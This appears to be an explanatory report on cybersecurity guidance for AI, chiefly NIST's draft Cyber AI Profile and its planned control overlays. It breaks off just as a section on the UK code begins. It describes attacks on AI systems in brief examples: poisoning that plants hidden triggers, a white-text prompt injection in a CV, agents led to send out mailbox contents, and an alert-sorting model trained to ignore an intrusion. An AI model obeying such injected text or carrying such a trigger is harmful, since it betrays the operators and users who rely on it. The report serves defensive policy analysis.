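# Cybersecurity guidance for AI: developers, adopters, offensive users and defenders

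## The four groups that need guidance, and what a profile is

Cybersecurity guidance for artificial intelligence (AI) is the frameworks, standards, codes and laws that tell organisations how to protect AI systems and how to defend themselves against attackers who use AI. Much of it comes from governments and standards bodies. One of the broadest examples is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) addresses any organisation that uses AI, develops it, wants it for its own defence or has to withstand attacks made with it. Its intended readers include companies that train models and hospitals that have never bought one but could be attacked with AI.

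### Four positions

A developer trains, fine-tunes or builds AI models or systems (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples). Google, for example, makes Gemini, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text and produce text. Google has to stop competitors, foreign intelligence services, its own staff and others from stealing a copy of the trained model or tampering with its training data. It can also change nearly everything about the model. If Gemini obeys malicious instructions too readily, Google can retrain it, filter its inputs and outputs, or withdraw it.

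An adopter uses an AI system that someone else built. In September 2026 the US government opened America.gov, a portal where people ask about public services in plain language. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, it runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and the government planned to add passport renewal and enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal's operators would then have to protect personal records from intruders and from the models' mistakes. They cannot retrain Gemini, but they can configure it, restrict the data and tools it reaches, switch to another supplier or stop using it. If the weakness is in the model itself, they have to wait for Google to fix it.

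An offensive user wants AI to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. US Cyber Command, which carries out the American military's operations in foreign networks, is a state example. Commercial offensive users are mostly penetration testers, firms that a client pays to break into the client's own network and report how they did it. They use much the same techniques as criminals, but they have authorisation. An offensive user must protect its findings and tools, because a thief could use a list of unrepaired flaws in a bank's network, and a rival state could use a military unit's tools. It chooses its targets, sets its rules and decides how to handle the results. It often has no control over the model, so if the developer has trained the model to refuse hacking requests, the offensive user needs the developer's permission to use it for that work.

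A defender must protect itself against attackers who use AI, whether or not it uses AI itself. For example, a county hospital with no AI may have to keep patient records private and its wards running while facing a criminal gang that encrypts files and demands payment. According to Megas and colleagues, AI gives such a gang more speed and scale, convincing fake audio and video, and help for members who previously lacked the skill. The hospital can't control the gang's model, so it can only change its own systems and habits, for instance by repairing flaws sooner, asking for stronger proof of identity at login, and teaching staff that a familiar voice on the telephone may be synthetic. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* also notes that some organisations may not use AI yet but still need ways to manage the risk from it.

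Defenders can also depend on developers for time to prepare. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before its release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. An operator with early access could use the model to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems before attackers can use it, but the operators given access may not include, for example, a county hospital.

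The four groups describe activities better than they describe organisations, because one organisation often belongs to several. Google trains Gemini, uses AI in its own offices, employs researchers who look for flaws in software, and is itself a constant target. The US government adopts Gemini for America.gov, but it is arguably also the developer of the service built around the model, and it also has Cyber Command. A smaller company can move into another group without noticing. For example, an insurer that buys a model and fine-tunes it on its own claims data becomes a developer of the altered model and has training data to guard.

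### What AI adds to ordinary security

Much of securing an AI system is ordinary work such as managing passwords, installing updates and making backups. Megas and colleagues assume that their readers already run a cybersecurity programme, and often write only that standard practices apply. But they find that AI systems behave less predictably than other software and that their faults are harder to find, confirm and document. Some faults are also in the model or its training data, which makes them hard to fix even after they are found.

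Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, often many billions of them, stored as files. A thief who copies the files can run the model where the developer cannot monitor it and retrain it until it no longer refuses any request, and the developer cannot recall the copy. An adopter that rents access to a model over the internet never holds the weights, so it hardly faces this risk.

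A model learns from examples called training data. An attacker who secretly adds chosen examples to this data can teach the model a hidden behavior, such as classifying any file that contains a certain phrase as harmless. Security researchers call this poisoning. The behavior is spread across the model's weights, so developers can't remove it by correcting a line of code. They usually go back to an earlier version of the model or retrain it on cleaned data. Megas and colleagues therefore suggest that incident plans cover old versions of the model, and possibly of the dataset, as well as old versions of the code.

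In prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the document it has to summarise as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. A job applicant could exploit this without breaking into anything, by adding an instruction to rank the CV first in white letters on a white page. Developers can train models to resist such text and adopters can limit the untrusted text their systems read, but neither measure fully solves the problem.

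AI agents are systems that take actions through tools, such as sending mail, running programs and changing records. They need accounts and permissions to do this, and the permissions determine how much damage they can do. A prompt injection can cause a chatbot to mislead the person reading its answer, but it can cause an agent with access to a mailbox to send the contents to a stranger. Megas and colleagues also warn that an agent may be able to reach data or tools that its user normally could not, so a junior employee might get a confidential file just by asking for it.

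### From an outcome to a control

The official documents that deal with these weaknesses come in several kinds, and their names are easy to confuse. A framework, in NIST's usage, is a catalogue of results that an organisation should aim for. In version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), NIST (2024) calls these results outcomes and stresses that they are "not a checklist of actions to perform". It sorts them under six Functions:

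- Govern: strategy, policy and responsibilities
- Identify: knowing what the organisation has and what threatens it
- Protect: the safeguards
- Detect: finding and analysing possible attacks
- Respond: containing an incident
- Recover: restoring normal work

The Functions are divided into Categories, and the Categories into 106 Subcategories, each of which is a single outcome. NIST designed the framework to be neutral about technology, and wrote in 2024 that it applied to AI systems too.

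A Community Profile applies those outcomes to needs that many organisations share, such as those of one sector, technology or type of threat. An organisation can base its own target on this profile. The slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2025) describe a Community Profile as a common starting point from which organisations can explain where and why they deviate.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads incoming invoices and prepares payments. The relevant outcome in the framework, PR.AA-05 under Protect, doesn't mention AI. To achieve this outcome, the company sets access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and follows the principles of least privilege (nobody has more access than the job requires) and separation of duties (nobody can complete a sensitive task alone).

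In the draft profile, Megas and colleagues keep that outcome and add the consideration that organisations should treat AI systems separately from other entities on the network, give them their own permissions, and grant an agent only what its role requires. They also propose a separate priority, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), for each of three purposes. PR.AA-05 gets a 1 for securing AI systems, a 2 for using AI in defence and a 1 for resisting attacks made with AI. The same row also references twelve controls.

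A control is a specific safeguard, concrete enough for an auditor to check. The twelve come from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue that groups controls into families such as Access Control. One of these controls is AC-6, least privilege. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces its text, which allows only the access that assigned tasks require, for both users and "processes acting on behalf of users". The invoice agent is such a process, so the company might give it an account that can read the invoice folder and draft payments but cannot approve them, and leave approval to a person.

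For this last step, Megas and colleagues took the list of controls unchanged from an existing table that links the framework to SP 800-53, so a payroll program without AI would get the same twelve controls. The profile's advice about AI ends with the consideration, and the company has to work out for itself what AC-6 means for an agent.

A control overlay can fill that gap. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* provides three ready-made sets of security controls, called baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Impact measures how much harm a failure would do. An overlay adjusts a baseline for a particular community, technology or environment. STIG Viewer marks AC-6, the least-privilege control, for moderate and high impact only. A company that rated its invoice agent as low-impact would therefore not find least privilege in its baseline, but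 an overlay written for agents could add it. NIST is preparing overlays for several uses of AI.

A code of practice sets out what a given type of organisation should do and is normally voluntary; the British government has issued one for the security of AI. A law imposes duties and usually penalties, as the European Union's AI Act does. Voluntary guidance can also become binding. NIST notes that governments can make its framework mandatory, US federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, and any large customer can write either document into a contract.

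### "Super Intelligence" in American titles

Since the autumn of 2026, American documents have used two names for the same technology. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires US executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term to cover the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence. The order does not require agencies to change regulations, contracts or other documents that they had already issued.

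NIST's titles therefore no longer match. On 20 October, it renamed its overlay project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The project page now has the new name, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, and a note that earlier publications are unchanged. The profile's page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, but the draft it links to still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

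The new term can mislead readers because AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, whereas an overlay for "predictive SI" could apply to a simple program that scores loan applications. Usage also varies within the United States. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials had mostly complied but that both terms appeared on departments' websites, and that California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". The two terms may not stay interchangeable, because the September order also asked for draft legislation within 60 days to give "Super Intelligence" its own federal definition, which might widen or replace the existing definition of AI.

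## The NIST Cyber AI Profile: one document for every organisation

NIST began work on the Cyber AI Profile with a concept paper in February 2025 and discussed it at a public workshop that April. In August and September it held three public working sessions, one on each of the profile's main subjects. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for later sessions, reports that participants consistently demanded that the profile build on what already exists and not create something new for AI. When NIST announced the result on 16 December 2025, more than 6,500 people had joined the project's community of interest.

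The result was a preliminary draft, NIST Internal Report 8596. In NIST's process this stage comes before the "initial public draft", and Megas and colleagues warn that the document may change significantly. The public sent more than 1,400 comments during the 45-day comment period. NIST held a second workshop in January 2026 and three online sessions in the spring: 28 April on priorities and wording, 5 May on technical content such as AI agents, and 12 May on formats for readers in different roles.

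NIST had planned to release the initial public draft in 2026. In mid-November, its project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the preliminary draft from the previous December, so organisations had no later version to work from.

### Four audiences and no definition of AI

Megas and colleagues name four audiences: organisations that use AI, develop it, want it for defence or face attacks made with it. These include developers, adopters and defenders, but not offensive users. The tables mention penetration testing, for example in a suggestion that organisations consider AI-assisted testing tools to keep pace with attackers, but only as something a defender does to improve its own security. A penetration tester would not learn from the profile how to protect a list of a client's weaknesses, or how to get access to a model that will help find them.

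The Cyber AI Profile also does not define AI, so that it stays useful as the field changes. Its examples include large language models, search engines, recommendation systems, programs that follow rules written by people, and A* search, a decades-old method for finding the shortest route between two points. This saves organisations from arguing about whether a product is "really" AI. With examples this broad, a county hospital that has never knowingly bought AI probably has some, perhaps in its search engine or the program that schedules its operating theatres.

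Because the Profile is one document for every organisation, some of its advice doesn't fit everything it covers. One of the general considerations is based on the claim that AI output is unpredictable. That is true of a chatbot, but a route planner that uses A* will return the same route every time if the map hasn't changed. The Profile identifies some considerations that apply only to certain kinds of AI, but elsewhere readers have to work out whether a sentence applies to their system.

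### Secure, Defend and Thwart

The profile has three Focus Areas, Secure, Defend and Thwart, and an insurance company could need all of them. If it uses a model to set premiums, Secure covers protecting the model, the model's training data and the systems connected to it. Defend applies if the company's security team uses AI to pick out the real attacks from thousands of alerts. Thwart covers attacks in which criminals use AI, for instance to write malicious software that the company's antivirus program doesn't recognise.

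These purposes overlap. The program that sorts alerts is itself an AI system, and an attacker might train it to ignore an intrusion. Megas and colleagues describe how this could happen if the program keeps learning from daily activity. The attacker could repeatedly trigger an alarm without doing harm, until the model learns to treat that behaviour as a false alarm. The insurer therefore has to secure the program before relying on it for defence. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the profile, said in NIST's announcement that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three".

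The Focus Areas describe purposes, not roles, so there is no separate column for developers. Google and the insurer that rents Gemini would both look under Secure, which the Cyber AI Profile describes as managing the challenges of "integrating AI into organizational ecosystems and infrastructure". That description fits the insurer's situation better than Google's. NIST has since considered ways to add roles.

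The tables have a row for each of the framework's 106 Subcategories. Each row starts with the outcome and any considerations that apply to more than one Focus Area, followed by one cell each for Secure, Defend and Thwart. Each of these cells contains a proposed priority, sample considerations and references to other documents. Some Defend cells also list opportunities, which are ways AI could help achieve the outcome.

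The priorities have these meanings:

- 1, high: the most critical outcomes for that Focus Area, which an organisation should typically address first with the resources it has
- 2, moderate: the next ones to address
- 3, foundational: generally important, but perhaps less urgent

Megas and colleagues add that "foundational" doesn't mean low priority, and that organisations may raise or lower any number to suit their circumstances. They call the rating subjective and say it is based on observations in the field, expert judgement or both.

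Secure has 23 high priorities, Defend has 28 and Thwart has 24. Only six outcomes are high priorities in all three: finding vulnerabilities, identifying threats, estimating their likelihood and impact, training all staff, keeping logs, and establishing the cause of an incident. An organisation could reasonably start with those six before deciding which Focus Area matters most.

The references are less complete. Under Secure and Defend, they include ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. Many Thwart cells contain only a note that AI-specific references are pending. The tables omit NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework because the agency was revising it.

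### Four rows from the tables

The following rows show how much the advice varies with the reader's position.

| Subcategory | Outcome, in short | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-05 | The organisation understands and communicates what it depends on | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GV.RM-02 | It sets, communicates and maintains its risk appetite and risk tolerance | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PR.PS-02 | It maintains, replaces and removes software according to risk | 3 | 3 | 1 |
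| DE.CM-06 | It monitors outside service providers for possible security problems | 1 | 2 | 2 |

GV.OC-05 is most useful to an adopter. Under Secure, Megas and colleagues advise organisations to identify the business outcomes that rely on AI and tell the relevant teams. Users should know how the system makes decisions, how to spot its mistakes and what to do about them. The company whose AI agent prepares invoice payments might note that its suppliers go unpaid if the agent stops, and make sure somebody can still do the job by hand. If the company also uses AI to detect intrusions, under Defend they advise it to have people check the results and to set a confidence threshold below which alerts don't trigger automatic action.

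A developer can apply the same row to what it buys, such as rented computing power. But its customers' dependence on its model falls under the row above, GV.OC-04. The task there under Secure is to communicate the intended use and known limits of AI. The two rows are connected in practice, because an adopter can hardly explain to its staff when a model makes mistakes unless the developer has told it. The tables don't assign one row to developers and the other to adopters. The hospital, as a defender, gets a 3 in both rows and a note that standard practices apply. That seems right, since it depends on the same services whether or not its attackers use AI.

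GV.RM-02 covers statements of risk appetite, which is how much risk an organisation is willing to take in general, and risk tolerance, which sets more specific limits. A hospital might decide that no serious known flaw may stay in its network for more than 30 days. If AI lets attackers exploit new flaws within days, that limit is too loose, so it makes sense that Thwart gets the 1. But the cell's only advice is that new recommendations on risk tolerance may be needed as AI-enabled attacks emerge, so the hospital would know that the matter is urgent but not which limits to change.

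The Secure and Defend cells in that row have identical text: organisations should integrate AI-specific risks into their formal statements and update them regularly. To do this, Google might need to decide how large a risk of losing Gemini's weights it can accept, and the operators of America.gov might need to decide how many wrong answers about Medicare are too many. The text gives neither organisation an example to start from for these very different decisions.

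Thwart and Secure differ most on PR.PS-02. Under Thwart, Megas and colleagues warn that AI-enabled attacks could target insecure, untested or unmaintained code, and they call for additional scanning and replacement. The hospital can act on this by looking for old software on its network, starting with whatever is reachable from the internet, and it has a reason to do so before working on most of the other 105 subcategories. Under Secure, the same work gets a priority rating of 3 and a note that standard practices apply. The general considerations add only that organisations should regularly update the software libraries on which AI systems run.

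That is true for a developer, but updating libraries won't repair a fault in the model. Megas and colleagues note in a different row, PR.IR-03, that creating a resistant model may be difficult if older versions share the same weakness. An adopter's supplier may also update the model without being asked, and according to ID.RA-07, the row on managing changes, even a small change to an AI system may introduce risks that nobody can know in advance. The adopter should therefore test its system again after an update, but the row about maintaining software doesn't include that advice.

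DE.CM-06 gets a 1 under Secure because so many organisations get their AI from outside providers. Under general considerations, the Profile suggests logging requests, responses and related data. The invoice company could record what its agent sends to the rented model and what comes back, and investigate if the answers suddenly change, but it can't see inside the provider's systems. For a developer, the row covers its own suppliers. The developer is also the provider that others are trying to monitor, and it decides how much they can see, but the row has no advice for it in that role.

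The hospital gets a 2 in this row. The explanation is that a supplier's update may introduce a new vulnerability that attackers could find with AI, and every additional supplier gives them another possible way in. A hospital that uses an outside billing company and has its scanners maintained remotely can act on this even if it owns no AI.

### Complaints about the numbers

According to NIST's summary of the comments, readers found the priority scheme unclear and asked for different terms, sharper definitions or an additional level. They also asked how NIST had arrived at the numbers, and what it meant when the same Subcategory had different priorities in different Focus Areas.

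The last question matters most for a single document with many audiences. A company that uses AI and also expects attacks from people who use it will find priorities of 3 and 1 beside the same task, maintaining its software, which it can only do once. The cautious solution is to use the most urgent number in each row, but then 48 of the 106 Subcategories become high priority. If Cuthill is right that every organisation will have to deal with all three Focus Areas, this solution makes nearly half of the framework high priority for everyone.

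The word "foundational" also caused trouble. PR.DS-11, the row on making, protecting and testing backups, gets a 3 under Thwart. If a gang encrypts a hospital's files, working backups could decide whether the hospital has to consider paying a ransom. Megas and colleagues use a 3 to mean only that AI gives no special reason for urgency, but a hospital director looking for savings could easily take it to mean that backups can wait. NIST acknowledges that organisations may use the profile to justify requests for resources, and that a low rating would make it harder to get money for something essential.

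### "Standard cybersecurity practices apply"

Megas and colleagues use this phrase where they found no considerations specific to AI and regard an organisation's existing security programme as sufficient. It appears in almost half of the 318 cells for the three Focus Areas. It is in about 70 of the 106 cells under Thwart, nearly 60 under Secure and only about 20 under Defend. Thwart, which covers defending against AI-enabled attacks, therefore offers the least new advice, even though the organisations it addresses may know the least about AI.

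Some of this is unavoidable, because protection against an attacker with AI is often the same as protection against one without it. The Cyber AI Profile is less convincing when it refers readers to Defend for further guidance, as it does in more than a dozen of the Thwart cells. Defend is about using AI for security, so the Profile in effect advises a hospital without AI security tools to get some, and offers no alternative if the hospital can't afford them.

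Some commenters found the phrase ambiguous, because organisations differ in what they consider standard. In regulated fields, it might include rules on safety and quality as well as security. An organisation that already uses the phrase in its own policies might think NIST was adding a second set of expectations. Other commenters thought the phrase hid real differences. They argued that standard controls don't fully cover the risks language models face from theft of their weights, attacks through prompts and training data. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for things like monitoring data, the privileges of agents and the tests a system must pass before it goes back into service.

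NIST replied that, for example, encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting other data in storage. This is correct for the encryption itself, but it is a narrow answer to the objection. In the row on stored data, PR.DS-01, NIST explains how poisoned or corrupted data can damage a model and concludes that the usual encryption and backups are enough, without mentioning model weights. A developer may already know how to encrypt a file but could still use a reminder that the weights are the file a foreign intelligence service would most like to copy.

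NIST's preferred replacement is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is clearer because it no longer depends on what counts as standard. NIST also drafted a longer definition reminding organisations to apply their usual safeguards to AI components, the systems connected to them and the channels through which AI produces output or acts. It preferred a shorter version that keeps the claim that existing security programmes are sufficient. With the new wording, NIST would still have to show that it had looked hard enough in the cells where it found nothing.

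### The case for dropping the priorities

In December 2025, NIST promised that the finished profile would suggest "key actions to prioritize". By April 2026, it preferred to remove the priorities. The alternatives it offered were to keep the three priority levels but define and apply them more consistently, to add a fourth level for work that has to come first, or to replace the priorities with a scale showing how far AI changes the usual practice.

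NIST's main reason is that the profile's readers vary so much. Priorities can work well in a profile for one sector, whose members have similar systems and obligations. But a hospital, a shop and a power company use AI differently and under different rules, and some have far more mature security programmes than others. One set of numbers can't suit them all, and NIST doesn't want to write a separate set for each sector.

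It also raises the concern that profiles could conflict. NIST has produced profiles for finance, manufacturing and telecommunications, among others, and a bank might want to use its sector's profile together with the one for AI. If the two profiles rank the same outcome differently, the bank has to choose between them. Another bank may choose differently, and the banks would lose some of the common language that profiles are supposed to provide.

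Another reason is that AI changes fast, so today's priorities might soon be ordinary practice. The profile's history supports this, since NIST had not replaced the first draft after eleven months. But the considerations, which NIST intends to keep, could also become outdated. An outdated paragraph about AI agents could mislead a reader as much as an outdated number.

NIST also notes that priorities are optional and that two of its existing technology profiles omit them, one on satellite navigation and timing and one on hybrid satellite networks. These may be weaker precedents than they seem, because NIST describes their tables as covering the applicable Subcategories, so readers can infer something about what matters from the selection. The AI profile covers all 106 Subcategories, so without priority numbers it would give readers neither a selection nor an order.

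NIST replies that the considerations, rationales, opportunities and references will still help organisations set their own priorities. This is plausible for PR.PS-02, because its Thwart cell would still contain the warning about unmaintained code without the 1. It is less plausible for DE.AE-07, the row on using threat intelligence to analyse suspicious events, where the Thwart cell has a 1, the phrase about standard practices and a pointer to Defend, but no explanation. If NIST removes the number and rewrites the phrase, the hospital will learn from the cell only that there is nothing specific to AI to consider, although the authors had placed this outcome among the 24 most critical for resisting attacks made with AI. The Thwart cells on monitoring networks (DE.CM-01) and ranking incidents (RS.MA-03) have the same problem.

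The loss will also be greater for small organisations. A large bank has staff who can read 106 rows, compare them with the bank's own risks and produce a ranking that suits it better than NIST's. A county hospital may have two people to look after all of its computers. Staff in that position are the most likely to follow NIST's numbers as printed, including the misleading ones, and have the least time to work out better ones.

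The alternative scale, which would rate the difference AI makes to each outcome as minimal, significant or substantial, might have kept some of what they need. That difference depends less on the reader's sector than urgency does, so NIST's argument about breadth has less force against it. A small organisation with a working security programme could go straight to the rows where AI makes the most difference. The hospital, however, wouldn't learn from the scale that it should replace its old software first, because AI has changed how soon an attacker might exploit that software but has done little to change the work of replacing it.

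## The NIST control overlays: separate guidance for each use of AI

The Cyber AI Profile does not explain what a control such as least privilege means for an AI system. Participants at the April 2025 workshop had asked for such help before there was a draft. Katerina Megas, the profile's lead author, told MeriTalk that they saw a use for the framework but also wanted guidance on implementing security controls. In August 2025, NIST responded with a concept paper for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), the project it has called COSIS since October 2026. The paper proposes five overlays, each adjusting the SP 800-53 catalogue for a different use of AI.

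### The five overlays

NIST plans to publish the overlays in four volumes, after an introductory volume (IR 8605) that explains the method. The descriptions below come mostly from NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*.

| Volume | Overlay | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Programs that forecast or classify, for example to screen job applicants or decide on credit |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request |
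| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | Links between SP 800-53 and two NIST documents written for developers |
| IR 8605D | Using a single agent | An agent that acts with limited human supervision |
| IR 8605D | Using multi-agent systems | Several agents that coordinate their actions |

NIST defines four of these overlays by the kind of AI an organisation runs and only the developer overlay by the organisation's role, so many organisations don't have to decide which group they belong to. For example, the overlay for users of predictive AI covers fine-tuning, so the insurer that fine-tunes a bought model can start there. An organisation that runs several kinds of AI can combine overlays.

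The overlays cover less than their titles suggest. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (2025), a slide deck presented for NIST by Victoria Pillitteri and Apostol Vassilev, describes the generative use case as staff using a language model for internal work such as summarising documents and analysing data. The model may run on the organisation's own computers or a supplier's, and may look things up in company files, on the web or both. America.gov also uses language models, but its users are members of the public, any of whom may try to misuse it. Its operators could use much of this overlay but would have to add protection against misuse by the public.

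The developer overlay also differs in kind from the others, since NIST describes it as a mapping from SP 800-53 to its existing advice on secure development and to a draft on preventing the misuse of models. A mapping could help Google show an auditor which controls its existing practices satisfy, but it would add little to the guidance in those two documents on protecting Gemini.

### How NIST makes an overlay

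For the January 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) wrote an annotated outline of the predictive overlay, based on two examples. In one, a company analyses sensor data to predict when its machines will fail and automatically orders maintenance. In the other, an employer uses a model to scan CVs, predict which candidates will succeed and do the first round of screening. The employer then updates the model with the results of interviews and hires. The company owns its sensor data, but anyone, including an attacker, can send the employer a CV.

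NIST makes the overlay in three steps:

1. It takes the attacks and countermeasures in its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and finds the SP 800-53 controls that address them.
2. It identifies the controls that an organisation presumably has already, which it takes to be the moderate-impact baseline.
3. It tailors the controls to the use case.

Tailoring a control can mean changing what it requires, filling in a value that the catalogue leaves open, or adding an explanation. An overlay can also add controls that are not in the baseline. The outline works through eleven example controls, five of which are in the moderate baseline. For each one, it lists the stages of the model's life at which the control applies and the attacks it addresses. NIST lists another 48 candidates, from event logging to automatic voltage controls, but does not work through them.

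The entry for AC-6, least privilege, gives a first answer to the question the profile left open for the company with the invoice agent. NIST suggests that training, everyday operation and monitoring should each have its own identity, and that the accounts used for them should have access only to specific data, model files and computing resources. NIST wrote this guidance for predictive AI, but the invoice company could apply it today.

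### One control, before and after

RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning, illustrates the whole process. In the general catalogue, the control requires an organisation to scan for weaknesses but leaves a blank for the timing, labelled "organization-defined frequency and/or randomly in accordance with organization-defined process". The employer with the CV model might enter "monthly".

In the overlay, NIST fills the blank with three occasions: when the system goes into service, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline (the chain of programs that feeds it data), and at intervals the organisation sets according to risk. If the employer significantly changed its model the day after a monthly scan, it would now scan again at once instead of waiting four weeks.

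NIST then explains what to scan in a predictive system, which has parts that ordinary office systems lack, such as machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries with frequent updates, and the model's own files. It asks organisations to consider how their existing scanning tools and routines can cover these parts.

This is more useful than the profile's advice to update libraries regularly, because the employer knows when to scan and what to include. But NIST doesn't define a "significant" change, and under another control, CM-04, it warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, so the employer can't judge significance by the size of a change. It would have to test the model's behaviour afterwards, or scan after every change to be safe.

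### Are the controls "largely similar"?

The project depends on the premise that the controls for AI will "largely be similar to those required for any type of software", which Pillitteri and Vassilev put in their slides and NIST repeated in January. If that is right, organisations can keep their existing controls, and auditors can keep their procedures for checking them. In its invitation to the September 2025 presentation, NIST (2025) told organisations that they "don't have to start from scratch".

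RA-05 mostly supports the premise. A machine-learning library is ordinary software, so a scanner can find a known flaw in it and an update can repair it. The other examples mostly support the premise too. NIST didn't change what any of the eleven controls requires. It filled in a blank in RA-05 and only added explanation to the other ten.

However, RA-05 doesn't cover poisoning. An attacker could slip chosen examples into the employer's training data so that the model approves any CV containing a certain phrase. Scanners mostly look for published flaws, and this one would be unpublished because it exists only in the employer's model. The employer could scan on all three of NIST's occasions, find every library up to date and still have a model that approves the attacker's candidates.

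Other controls in the outline address this problem. Under SI-04(02), which covers real-time monitoring, NIST calls for automated methods to identify poisoning attempts, and its further candidate controls include checks on where data and components come from. But NIST doesn't name a method for detecting poisoning or indicate how often one would succeed. An organisation that already applies this control has monitoring tools, but may have to find out for itself that they don't recognise a poisoned example.

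The same thing happens with SC-07(10), on preventing data from leaving the network. A security team would normally look for large files going to unfamiliar addresses, but a model can also reveal its training data in ordinary answers if somebody asks the right questions. NIST recommends testing for this, with a frequency that depends on how sensitive the data is. The control has the same name, but a team that is good at watching network traffic would need to learn a different skill. The premise is therefore more convincing for the catalogue of controls than for the work of carrying them out.

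The overlays for language models and agents will be harder to get right. Under SI-03(08), NIST suggests examining a predictive model's input for hidden commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a name. Programmers can reliably prevent this by making the database treat everything in that field as data. Language models have no such defence, so a filter that looks for commands will miss some prompt injections. If NIST repeated this comparison in the later overlays, it could give readers false confidence.

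NIST staff have been more cautious about agents. At the January workshop, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for security, said that agents share some threats with traditional software but face others that come from connecting a model's output to tools. In May, more than 400 people took part in another NIST workshop, on responding to AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not detect prompt injection or unauthorised actions by an agent. Isolating one computer may also fail to stop an agent with access to several services.

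In its report on that workshop, NIST concluded that the usual incident-response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" with AI, as quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This is expert opinion, not a test result, and it concerns only one part of security. Still, it suggests that "largely similar" was easier to defend for a program that predicts when a machine will break down.

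### Who could use them

The overlays suit organisations that already use SP 800-53, including federal agencies and government contractors. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that contractors have to implement the catalogue under federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. These organisations can compare an overlay with their existing controls and address the differences. NIST doesn't require anyone to use the overlays.

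The overlays may assume too much to be useful to a small adopter. In September 2025, Pillitteri and Vassilev assumed that readers had a security programme, an explicit risk tolerance, a set of controls and a way of checking them. By January, NIST had added the entire moderate baseline to this list. A shop that rents a model to predict its sales may have none of this. It could still pick out single entries, such as the one on least privilege, but the advice would be about adjusting controls it had never set up.

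NIST asked the workshop whether the moderate baseline captures the risks of AI and what the alternatives were, and it intends to revisit the assumption. The moderate baseline is too demanding for the shop, but a developer trying to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service might reasonably start from the high-impact baseline.

NIST's outline reduces the concept paper's four predictive use cases to two, and both now cover models on an organisation's own computers as well as models that a supplier hosts. NIST says its explanations may distinguish between these arrangements, but none of the eleven examples sets out which tasks fall to the customer and which to the supplier. Under SA-11(02), for instance, NIST expects developers to keep track of weaknesses in the model, data and tools, and assumes that the method is the same whether the organisation trained the model or bought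 it. But an employer that bought its CV model can't analyse training data it has never seen, although it can ask the supplier for the results.

Offensive users don't have an overlay. The candidate controls include penetration testing, but only for testing the AI system that the organisation wants to protect. A testing firm that runs its own agents could use the agent overlays to restrict what those agents can reach, which matters when they work inside a client's network. Like the profile, the five use cases don't cover the firm's access to models or the protection of its findings.

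Every overlay protects an AI system, and NIST hasn't planned one for protecting ordinary systems from attackers who use AI. A defender that runs no AI, like the county hospital, therefore has no overlay to use, though it can use the Thwart column in the profile. If the hospital bought a program that uses AI to pick out suspicious logins, the predictive overlay could help protect that program from tampering.

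### What exists today

NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it promised drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A by the third quarter, which ended in June, and final versions of all the volumes in 2027 if it had the resources. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, it still offered only the concept paper and the January outline there, and none of the five volumes was available as a public draft.

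NIST is also revising the taxonomy it uses to choose the controls. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST may therefore have to redo some of its mapping for the predictive overlay. The new edition should be more useful for the two agent overlays, which the company with the invoice agent needs most and which NIST plans to publish last.

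## The UK code and the European rules: duties assigned by role

NIST's documents mostly leave customers and suppliers to work out who does what. The British government and the European Union (EU) instead define roles and give each role its own duties. The British duties are voluntary, while the EU's are law, though most of the EU's security duties won't apply until December 2027 or later.

### Five roles in the British code

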